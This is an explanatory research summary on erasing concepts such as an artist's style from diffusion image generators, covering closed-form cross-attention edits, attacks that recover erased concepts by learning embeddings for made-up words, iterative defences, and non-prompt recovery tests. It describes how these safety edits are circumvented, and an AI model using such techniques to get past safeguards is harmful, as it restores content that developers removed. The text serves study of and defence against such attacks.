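Developers of image generators have used closed-form updates since 2023 to erase concepts, such as an artist's style. A generator like Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into embeddings, which matrices in its cross-attention layers translate into signals that steer the image. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues edited those matrices in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023). To erase Van Gogh's style, for example, an editor can make the embedding for "Van Gogh" produce the output that "art" normally produces.

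The least-squares solution is MEMIT's formula, with the text embeddings to erase replacing the new keys and those to preserve replacing the stored keys.

The edit changes how the model responds to the name but does not alter the parts of the network that turn steering signals into brushstrokes.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues attacked this method and six others in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They kept the weights fixed and used example images to learn an embedding for a made-up word. With that word in the prompt, the models produced the erased concepts again. This closely resembles the prefix attack on language models, which also searches for an input that the formula did not cover.

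Recovery through learned embeddings also needs the same control, a comparison with a generator that has never seen the concept. Researchers originally developed these embeddings to teach a generator new concepts from a few pictures, so the example images may supply some of what appears to be recovered.

Gong, Chen and colleagues used the attack as part of the defence in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). Their method uses a formula to find a text embedding that still brings back the erased concept, erases that embedding too, and repeats the process. However, a finite number of rounds cannot establish that no other text embedding would bring the concept back.

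Some recovery methods do not use the text prompt. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish between steering a generator away from a concept and making it less able to produce the concept under any guidance. To tell the two apart, they give the model visual context or alter the steps by which it turns noise into an image. An edit to the matrices that process the prompt is better suited to steering, because a generator can work from a partly finished picture without the erased name.
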